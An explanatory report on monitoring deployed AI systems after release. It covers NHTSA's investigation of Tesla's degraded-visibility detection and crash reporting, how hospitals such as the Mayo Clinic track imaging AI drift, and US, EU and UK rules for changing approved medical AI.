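| | False collision warnings | Unexpected braking | Missed glare, fog or dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the driver noticed | A chime, a message and braking | A sudden loss of speed | No alert, or one immediately before impact |
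| What brought it to light | Customers' reports the next morning | Owners' complaints | Crash reports |
| Known crashes | None | None | Nine |
| Tesla's response | A correction within two days | Updates about three months after complaints began to rise | Work on an update seven months after the fatal crash |

When a car brakes on an empty road, the driver can see at once that the software is wrong and in effect supplies the label. When degradation detection misses glare and no obstacle lies ahead, the journey continues as normal and the driver has nothing to report. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the visibility investigation, compared with 1,182 in the braking case.

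The absence of complaints could also mean that missed glare is rare, but that would not explain why the owners of the nine cars that crashed sent none. Some of these owners may have dealt only with the police and their insurers, or never learned that the cameras had been blinded. The two investigations cover different cars and periods, so their numbers do not measure how common each fault was.

This difference matters to a company that uses feedback from drivers to tune its software. Suppose a system slows down needlessly 1,000 times a month and misses two real hazards. Engineers then raise the braking threshold, which cuts needless slowdowns to 200 but doubles the misses to four. Complaints would fall by about four-fifths, and the update would look like a success unless the company also counted misses. There is no public evidence that Tesla's braking updates had this effect. However, the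 agency asks about the same trade-off in its July letter, requesting details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on the number of misses.

### The crash-reporting order

Seven of the nine visibility crashes have report numbers under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Companies must report some crashes to the agency within one day of learning about them, and others within five days.

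The deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, so a report that arrives months later may still be on time. In 2025 the agency opened an audit to check whether Tesla's reports were on time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to the company that October, lists more than 100 potentially delayed reports, including one of the visibility crashes. In it, the agency asks Tesla about database outages, faulty communication modules in cars and sets of data that had not been feeding into the reports. A crash-reporting system can also fail silently, because a broken data link produces the same empty list as a month without crashes, so the agency asks how Tesla finds out when part of its reporting system has stopped working.

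The reporting rules have also changed. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 significantly eased some reporting duties, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. A fall in reports after that date could therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. NHTSA also warns that some of its totals are too high because it can receive several reports of the same crash.

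Outsiders see less crash data than NHTSA does. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. A researcher who doesn't know the version can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update, and without the description it may be impossible to tell that glare was involved.

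In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with redacted records. Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged in the crashes they identified in November, but this alone does not show that the software caused them or that visibility was poor.

### Rates, near misses and corrected errors

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, but the order covers only crashes. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. Those figures alone would not be enough to judge degradation detection. Suppose drivers covered 1 billion miles with FSD, of which 1% were in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes would then be one per 111 million miles overall, but one per 1.1 million miles in poor visibility. Because glare also blinds human drivers, the agency could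 not tell whether FSD made those miles more dangerous without the crash rate of people driving similar cars in the same conditions.

Tesla publishes its own comparisons with human driving. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to the agency that these statistics appeared misleading and incomplete, and that they exposed gaps in the data the government collects. The letter is political advocacy, but the gap is real, because nobody outside Tesla can calculate its crash rate from the crash reports.

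The reports also leave out near misses and errors that drivers correct, so attentive drivers can make a poor system look safe. A software release that made more errors might not cause more crashes for months if drivers corrected nearly all of them. Crashes would increase only when some drivers began to pay less attention.

Tesla's cars record far more than the order requires, but engineers can learn from a missed hazard only if somebody finds it in the recordings. In one of the posts that the agency questions, Tesla wrote that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. A fleet of that size constantly encounters glare, fog and dust, but Tesla told the agency that it had not been able to identify even its crashes uniformly.

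## What hospitals have found when monitoring imaging AI

Hospitals are better placed than car regulators to notice a failing model, because they hold the images, the software's outputs and, eventually, many of the diagnoses. Few hospitals have published what they found. One detailed account, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose radiology team has put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019. It describes how the team monitors them and what problems were found.

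### What the Mayo Clinic logs

Twelve of the algorithms outline organs, vessels or other structures, and five process images, for example by removing noise. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one that measures body composition accounts for nearly four-fifths of these runs. Before the team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

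| Signal | What the team compares it with |
|---|---|
| Weekly number of runs | Limits based on previous years |
| Scanner model, image settings and patient characteristics | The data used to develop the algorithm |
| Image settings of runs that crashed | Settings of runs that finished |
| How often radiologists accept, reject or send back a result (four algorithms) | Limits based on previous years |
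| Outlines that specialists have corrected (three algorithms) | The algorithm's own outlines, using the Dice score |

IT staff get an automatic email when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Each week the team checks the trends, and an alert goes off if a new scanner model appears or an image setting falls outside the range seen before. Once a year the team reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for feedback.

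Most of these signals show whether the software is running and whether people use it. The corrected outlines come closest to measuring accuracy, and they require no extra work because specialists already produce them as part of their job. But a specialist who starts from the software's outline may leave a plausible error in place, so the Dice score is probably too high. For nine of the 17 algorithms, the team has no formal record of what reviewers thought of the results.

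### What went wrong

Two algorithms stopped running altogether. One traces nerve pathways in brain MRI scans and normally runs about 29 times a week. Somebody had changed the text description attached to the images, so the routing software no longer recognised them. IT staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team had updated the routing rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and it stopped receiving images after changes to the hospital's IT systems. The team retired it because another model was already available.

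A weekly email listing the number of runs revealed both problems. Such counts work less well for rarely used software. Three of the 17 algorithms average three or four runs a week. If requests arrive at random, an algorithm that averages three will have none in about one week out of 20.

A third problem took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the crashes, but each case looked different. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Only the annual review showed that most failures involved very large images or very thin slices, often from new photon-counting CT scanners. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with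 slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began developing a new model.

Staff at least knew from the crashes that something was wrong. The old algorithm had been trained only on scans from conventional CT scanners, whose images differ in contrast from those of the new ones. Under the revised rules, it could still receive sufficiently small scans from the new scanners. Cook and colleagues do not report whether its outlines on those scans were as accurate as before.

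The team also noticed an unexpected jump in how many body composition results radiologists were reviewing. A new user had been responding to them by mistake while looking for results from a kidney stone algorithm. This matters because accepting a result can add it to the patient's record, and the mistake shows that users can click "accept" without having carefully assessed the result.

Cook and colleagues do not describe any algorithm that kept producing results after it became less accurate. There may have been none, but signals that mainly track crashes and usage could easily miss such a decline.

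### Breast screening after the equipment changed

Breast screening provides clearer examples of models that kept running while their behaviour changed. Screening services track the recall rate, which is the share of women they call back for further tests. They can calculate it without waiting for a diagnosis.

Between 2016 and 2019, a Scottish service upgraded the software on four of its mammography machines. Researchers later ran a commercial AI product on the stored images, and its recall rate was roughly three times as high on images taken after the upgrades, although the AI had not changed. They traced the jumps to the upgrades using technical information stored with each image. Radiologists looking at the same images recalled about as many women as before, so their recall rate did not reveal the problem.

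In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a live trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites in London, where its results did not affect care. They had set the recall threshold using images from 2016, but the trial took place in 2023. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI was flagging far too many women for recall and adjusted the threshold.

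| Service and period | AI recall rate (%) | First human reader's recall rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, before the upgrade (monthly range) | 8.3–13.2 | 3.8–6.9 |
| Scotland, after the upgrade (monthly range) | 23.8–38.6 | 2.5–7.9 |
| London service 1, original threshold | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| London service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| London service 2, original threshold | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| London service 2, adjusted threshold | 10.0 | 4.7 |

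The Scottish figures already include a correction for local conditions. With the maker's original threshold, the AI would have recalled nearly half of all women. Separate thresholds for the old and new machine software lowered the overall recall rate to 13%, and the AI would still have recalled 91% of the women whose cancers the service had found.

In London, the AI still ranked women with cancer above those without it about as well as in earlier tests, which suggests that the threshold was the main problem. Newer equipment may have contributed, since in the earlier tests the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same maker.

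In both places the AI recalled too many women, which a working clinic would notice from the extra appointments. If a machine upgrade lowered the AI's scores instead, it would recall fewer women, and a busy service might welcome the change. The missed cancers might not be found until the next routine screening, up to three years later. Screening also finds too few cancers for close monitoring. In the last four weeks of the London trial, the two services together screened about 1,400 women and would have found about 11 cancers a week, so one extra miss would lower that week's detection rate by 9 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both human and AI results and warn that these swings make drift hard to detect.

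Few such cases have been published, and in neither did the AI affect a patient's care. But such failures are not necessarily rare, because most studies could not have found one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most evaluations test one AI model at one site, on one machine. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tells users to expect fixed models to become less accurate as equipment, software and patients change. The mechanism is well established, but how often it causes serious harm is unknown. Draft guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to be particularly vigilant after a change to the AI or the scanner.

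### Radiologists' reports as labels

Run counts and recall rates cannot show whether a model's answers are right. Checking the answers requires labels, and the easiest source is the report that a radiologist writes about each scan. A language model can process thousands of these reports. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, used GPT-4o to do this at Emory, a US health system with 17 facilities. In a test on 200 reports, its labels matched those of expert readers 97% of the time.

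They used the labels to evaluate two products from the company Aidoc that look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. One checks scans that doctors ordered because they suspected a clot, and the other checks scans ordered for other reasons.

| Scans | Clots detected in tests for FDA clearance | Clots detected at Emory, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered to look for a clot | 94.9% | 86.8% |
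| Ordered for other reasons | 89.7% | 73.5% |

On scans ordered to look for a clot, the AI found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main artery's fork but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. Radiologists also find small clots harder to see, so the AI was least useful for the clots they most needed help finding.

The gap between the two columns is not evidence that the AI got worse over time. Emory's figures combine two years of scans, and its patients may have differed from those in the clearance tests. The researchers also could not confirm that Emory was running the version the FDA had cleared.

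Small errors in reading the reports could explain much of the gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot and the language model misreads 1% of the 900 negative reports as positive. It then counts 109 patients with clots, so an AI product that found 95 of the 100 real ones would appear to detect only 87%. GPT-4o misread 8% of negative reports in the test, but its error rate in practice must have been much lower for the AI to score 86.8%. The 97% test accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the main study, because the test figures imply that about two-thirds of the reports were positive, compared with one in ten in the main study. Mansuri and colleagues found similar patterns across subgroups in 500 cases that people had labelled, so reading errors are unlikely to explain everything.

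Other features of the study favour the AI. Radiologists saw its answer before writing their reports, which could have led them to report clots they would otherwise have overlooked. The researchers also left out 24% of the scans ordered to look for a clot, because the report was uncertain or described the images as inadequate. These were probably among the hardest scans for the AI too.

Language models did much worse in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had nine models read the reports of 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals to check a commercial product that detects bleeding inside the skull. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, one of the two best models recognised 85% of the reports that described bleeding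 but correctly classified only 72% of those that did not. A common mistake was counting scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

The AI product and the language models had disagreed on most of the reviewed reports, so the test was harder than routine use. But a hospital investigating possible AI errors would start with such disagreements, and many would turn out to be mistakes by the language model.

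The choice of language model also affected the product's measured performance. Its agreement with the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.52 when GPT-4o supplied them and 0.57 when all nine models voted, although the product's answers were the same in both cases. A hospital that switched language models halfway through the year could mistake the resulting change in agreement for a change in the product.

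Even a perfect reading of the reports recovers only what the radiologist saw. In a separate study of stored images, Kelly and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 screened women. The AI detected 91% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 54% when cancers found later were included. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original images, so the AI did not necessarily overlook the other 46%. Still, the difference shows that a score can depend strongly on which labels are available.

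### Shared registries

A single hospital may have too few cases to notice a decline, and it cannot tell whether others have the same problem. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, collects AI results, radiology reports and details of the scanner and software from participating sites. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry compares them with the AI results. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site can compare its rate of agreement with a national benchmark and with similar hospitals. The college calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them.

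Comparing results across hospitals can help to locate a fault. If agreement falls at every hospital that installed the same release, the release is the likely cause. If it falls at only one, staff can look for a new scanner or protocol there. But a comparison with the national average will miss a decline that affects all hospitals equally, so each site also needs to compare its results with its own earlier ones.

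Agreement between the radiologist and the AI has a more basic weakness, because it includes cases where both miss an abnormality. It can also rise because radiologists defer to the AI, as may have happened in the FAMOS test.

The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including detecting bleeding in the brain, collapsed lungs and neck fractures. A radiologist's report usually confirms or rules out these conditions within hours or days. The list does not include cancer detection or tumour outlining, for which reliable labels are much harder to get.

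The UK's Royal College of Radiologists also runs a registry, but it is voluntary. As of early 2025, it recorded only where hospitals used AI, not how well the AI performed. A hospital that suspects a fault can use the registry to find other hospitals with the same product and compare audits. The college's guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, has an appendix on the effects of AI software and scanner updates.

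### Who does the monitoring

Few radiologists in the available interviews had a system like the Mayo Clinic's. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early testing stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiology reports by hand, usually as a one-off evaluation before full use. Only one participant described using software to read the reports.

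Some departments ask radiologists to click a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One participant objected that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists record 40 of the errors but only 60 of the correct answers. The log would show an error rate of 40%, when the true rate is 5%. If the radiologists later became too busy to click, the number of recorded errors would fall even if the AI was getting worse.

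Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work "voluntarily without getting paid". Another said that the vendor had not suggested a way to monitor its product or set up a channel for feedback. The same participant wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event" because it was unclear what hospitals should report without one.

Most participants thought that vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for monitoring. But privacy rules may keep the vendor from seeing patient data, and the hospital may lack the staff to analyse it. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum", in which several professions help to introduce an AI tool but nobody takes charge of maintaining it. They interviewed 21 people and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. One senior informatics specialist recalled that about five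 years earlier, their institution had monitored nothing, and had then settled for a yearly check.

Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also have a reason not to monitor, because they are not always liable for harms they claim not to have known about. This incentive is plausible, but the interviews do not show that any hospital avoided monitoring for that reason.

Neither study can show what share of hospitals monitor their AI. Chow and colleagues invited 36 radiologists with an interest in AI, and 20 declined or did not reply. Departments with less interest in AI may well monitor less. The interviewer also worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16 participants. A larger survey from 2022, which Chow and colleagues cite, found that 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with radiologists' diagnoses.

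Luis and colleagues similarly describe current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, recommends making somebody responsible for monitoring each model and setting rules for when to stop using it. He also wants hospitals to store the AI's version with every result, which would make it easier to answer the question that Emory could not answer.

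### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

All the report-based methods depend on a radiologist reading the scan, which would no longer happen for normal chest X-rays if software reported them by itself. A product from Oxipit already has European certification to do this, although UK rules still require a human to sign off each report. Such software is attractive in the UK, which, according to Nash and colleagues, has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

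Hospitals usually find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one radiologist's reading with another's or with a later diagnosis. These audits need a human report, so they cannot find errors where there is none. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm would reveal the errors these audits miss, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices. They therefore propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of images.

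A radiologist who knows that the software has called every image in the sample normal may read less carefully, so the hospital could mix the images into the usual worklist without marking them.

Re-reading would take back some of the time saved. Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 60,000 are normal. Studies of software tuned to miss fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays found that it recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If it recognises half, it spares radiologists about 30,000 readings a year. Re-reading 10% of these would mean 3,000 readings a year. At that rate, it would take 18 months to re-read the 4,500 or so X-rays needed to detect a doubling of rare misses.

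Nash and colleagues do not say who would pay for this. If the hospital pays, the cost reduces the savings that justified buying the software, and a department short of radiologists may be tempted to shrink the sample. The maker could cover the cost by lowering its price, but it should not choose the images or judge the results, because it benefits from a low error count. Two of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed thought vendors should compensate hospitals for performance data, for example through discounts or paid research time.

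Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what is normal, and that trainees will not acquire one. They suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays at random and having trainees re-read images that the software has cleared. These readings could also count towards the audit, but trainees may miss the same subtle cancers as the software, so an experienced radiologist would still have to check some of the images that both have cleared.

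## Rules for changing and monitoring medical AI after approval

A hospital that finds a fault in a commercial AI product usually has to wait for the maker to repair it, and the maker may need a regulator's permission first. Regulators approve a medical device based on tests of one version, and once an adaptive model changes, that version is no longer in use. A fixed model's test results can also go out of date.

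US law lets the regulator review some changes to a medical AI model in advance, so the maker can make them later without a new application for each one. This is a compromise between requiring an application for every repair, which would keep faulty models in use for longer, and letting makers change anything they like, which would make the tests before approval mean little.

### The three parts of a US plan

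In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out listed changes without a new application. In its guidance of December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific, testable changes. For each, it states the expected effect on performance, how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
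2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the acceptance limits in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

A plan can cover retraining on new data, new makes of scanner or better performance for a group of patients, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The plan could let the maker extend the software to two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It would not cover a heat-sensing camera that it did not mention, or a version for patients to use by themselves.

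Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new application to claim this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

Most of the guidance is advice, but the plan has legal force. If a maker departs from it, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The FDA's summary of the version reissued in August 2025 describes the same three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), that version also covers when a change still needs a new application.

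### Retraining a lung-nodule detector

Suppose a maker sells software that marks lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on CT scans. The software finds 90% of nodules on the scanners used in its approval tests but only 82% on a new type of CT scanner. The maker's plan allows the company to retrain the software for new CT scanners up to twice a year. Engineers review each version, and every hospital gets the same one. The plan does not cover MRI scanners.

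The maker collects scans from 12 hospitals and reserves the scans from four of those hospitals for testing. Three radiologists mark each test scan independently, and a nodule counts if at least two marked it. The engineers who retrain the model never see the test scans. They train it on a mixture of old and new scans so that it does not lose accuracy on the older scanners.

The next table shows invented limits and results. The maker passes a test only if the result still meets the limit after allowing for sampling error.

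| Test | Limit in the plan | Result | After allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, nodules found | At least 85% | 360 of 400 (90%) | 87% |
| New scanner, nodules under 6 mm found | At least 70% | 96 of 120 (80%) | 73% |
| New scanner, false marks per scan | At most 1.5 | 1.2 over 500 scans | 1.3 |
| Older scanners, loss compared with the authorised version | Less than 3 points | 1 point over 1,000 nodules | 2.4 points |

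For the first test, the calculation is

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.87

If the test set had 100 nodules instead of 400, the same 90% detection rate would have a lower confidence limit of 84%, and the version would fail. The maker would then need more test scans, but not necessarily a better model.

The separate limit for small nodules prevents good results on large ones from hiding poor results on small ones. If the planned change makes the model fail any test, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release that version. If something else caused the failure, such as faulty test equipment, the maker may repeat the test.

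The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the maker compared it only with the most recent version, and allowed each update to be up to 3 points worse, the model could lose 12 points over four updates without failing a test.

Changes can also interact. Suppose that, to reduce false marks, the maker plans to raise the threshold for marking a nodule. If retraining lowers accuracy on older scanners by 1 point and the new threshold lowers it by 2.5, each change is within the limit on its own, ignoring sampling error. Together they could lower accuracy by 3.5 points, which exceeds the limit. The impact assessment should identify this before the maker releases either change.

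### A way back to the old version

The FDA asks makers whether they will have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. In this example, the maker first releases the update to five hospitals. Radiologists there read a random sample of scans from the new scanner without seeing the software's marks, until they have found 100 nodules. If the software missed 18 or more of these, the maker withdraws the update.

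A version that finds 90% of nodules would fail this check about 1% of the time, and one that finds 75% would fail about 96% of the time. But a version that finds 82%, no better than the old one, would fail only about half the time. The check therefore protects against a large failure but cannot replace the tests before release.

Going back to the old version would restore the original performance on older scanners, but the software would still find only 82% of nodules on the new one. For scans from the new scanner, the hospital may have to switch the software off and tell radiologists that they are reading without it.

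### Can a plan cover adaptation at each site?

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA says it "will consider" plans for "modifications that are implemented automatically", but notes that these have "an additional degree of complexity". It also allows for changes that differ between hospitals or even patients, if the maker describes the local conditions that justify them. Updates could range from yearly or less often to "continuously as the device adapts to new data during its use".

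The FDA suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. Approval is therefore possible but not assured.

The rest of the guidance would be hard to meet with test-time adaptation. A maker is supposed to test a change against limits set in advance, but an adapting model changes after every batch of unlabelled images. Software could test each new version on a stored set of labelled scans and use it only if it passes. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor already runs each version on stored labelled cases, but only to recalibrate its alarm.

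Testing on stored scans would reveal whether a version had collapsed, but not whether the model had become more accurate on the hospital's new scanner, which was the reason for adapting it. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inaccurate version will pass by chance. If the software tries 20 versions that are slightly too inaccurate, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid bias if they reuse test data.

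Record-keeping would be another problem. If each of 200 hospitals had its own model, and each model changed once a day, there would be 73,000 versions a year. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the version available to the user, including changes specific to one site. To investigate a missed cancer, the maker would have to reconstruct the version that read the scan.

Adjusting only the recall threshold at each hospital would fit the rules more easily. In the breast screening studies, much of the trouble came from thresholds that no longer suited the equipment. A manufacturer could test a range of thresholds in advance and let each hospital choose one within that range using local labelled cases. The model's other parameters would stay the same, and the earlier threshold would be easy to restore.

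Few makers have used plans of any kind: only 43 of the 794 devices in Dabek and colleagues' count had one.

### Generative AI and monitoring after release

Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes it harder to plan changes in advance. In August 2026, the FDA sought advice on this in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. The paper contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

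The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz explains that under US quality rules, a change in a device's design triggers new checks after release. But the performance of generative AI may drift without a separate design change. To detect this drift, the FDA suggests repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and monitoring for falling performance.

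Repeated testing on the same cases and clinician review of recent outputs would detect different failures. If a maker runs the same 1,000 test cases every month, a fall in the score shows that the model or its supporting software has changed. If the hospital bought a new scanner and used it with an unchanged model, the score would stay the same, because the test cases would still come from the old scanner. Clinicians who review recent outputs could detect both problems, but only if they read enough cases and judge them independently.

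The maker of a medical AI product may not control its model at all. Many generative products build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. Katten points out that monitoring may have to cover this model too. If the supplier replaces it, the product's answers can change even though its maker has released no update. Frequent benchmark tests would be useful in that case.

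Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily accept less evidence before approval. The agency has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, a question the discussion paper leaves open. The paper also doesn't settle how a maker should set acceptance limits for software whose outputs vary, since those limits normally come from a design specification.

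*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If a small difference in classification led to much heavier duties, makers might design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, wants duties to rise gradually with risk.

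The FDA plans to turn some of this into guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI. The agency also wants to finalise its broader January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

### The contract with ECRI

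In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical ways to detect, assess and reduce performance changes in AI devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency also runs a research programme, *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, on detecting changed inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of performance changes.

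On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit healthcare safety organisation, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in real-world use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker named no hospitals and gave no timetable or contract value.

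*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's blog post, gives more detail but is a weaker source. Yesil describes an advisory group of hospitals, public dashboards and 12 months of data from devices in use, with recruitment open until March 2027. He or she also calls the project a nationwide system that monitors performance in real time. Schabacker's account suggests this is at most a long-term aim, since ECRI is still recruiting the hospitals that will help design the method.

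The project will be able to detect more if hospitals supply confirmed diagnoses or independent readings as well as counts of scans and alerts.

ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

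The survey cannot give an error rate for imaging AI because respondents most often encountered programs that write notes from conversations with patients. The large share who were unsure whether an error had occurred still matters, because managers cannot report errors they don't know about.

### European Union law

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is one of two EU laws that makers of AI medical devices have to consider. If a change to a certified device could affect its safety or performance, the maker must get approval from the notified body that certified it, an independent organisation that assesses products for the EU market. Makers must also collect data on their devices in use and report serious incidents. They may also have to report a significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. These reports could reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance,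 but only if somebody recognises the errors and counts them.

The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, however, changes "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the maker planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the US plan and could in principle cover continuous adaptation.

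Article 15 addresses the feedback loop that can make adapting models collapse. If a system continues to learn, its maker must design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article sets no numerical limit, so a maker and its notified body would still have to agree on what evidence is enough.

The exception in Article 43 applies to assessment under the AI Act, so a planned change to a medical device could still need a notified body's approval under the device regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising that regulation, so the relationship between the two laws may change.

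An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date is intended for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, the device regulation is the main legal control on changes to medical AI.

### United Kingdom law

Great Britain regulates medical devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. Since 16 June 2025, amended rules in Great Britain have required manufacturers to run a more detailed system for monitoring devices in use. Manufacturers must report serious incidents and significant upward trends in other incidents.

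In October 2023 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and its US and Canadian counterparts published shared principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, which are not law, a plan should be limited to specific changes, match the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent and cover the product's whole life.

The MHRA named its project on adaptive AI "Ship of Theseus", after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same once every plank has been replaced. Regulators need to know how many parameters a maker can change before the original test results are no longer useful.

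In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Regulators agree more on planned changes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed a document to help regulators introduce change control plans (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

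### Delayed repairs and missed errors

Critics of heavy regulation have a good argument when a model is already failing. Suppose hospitals with the new CT scanner see 1,000 nodules a month, and the retrained detector would find 80 more of them than the old version. If the maker had to wait five months for permission to release it, 400 more nodules would go unmarked. Radiologists would notice many of these themselves, but the delay could still harm patients.

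A hasty repair can do more harm than the original fault. If the same hospitals see 10,000 nodules a month on older scanners, and the new version finds 3 percentage points fewer of them, it would miss an extra 300 a month. The overall result would be worse, even though the maker had fixed the problem on one scanner. This favours a plan that allows quick changes but requires tests on both old and new equipment.

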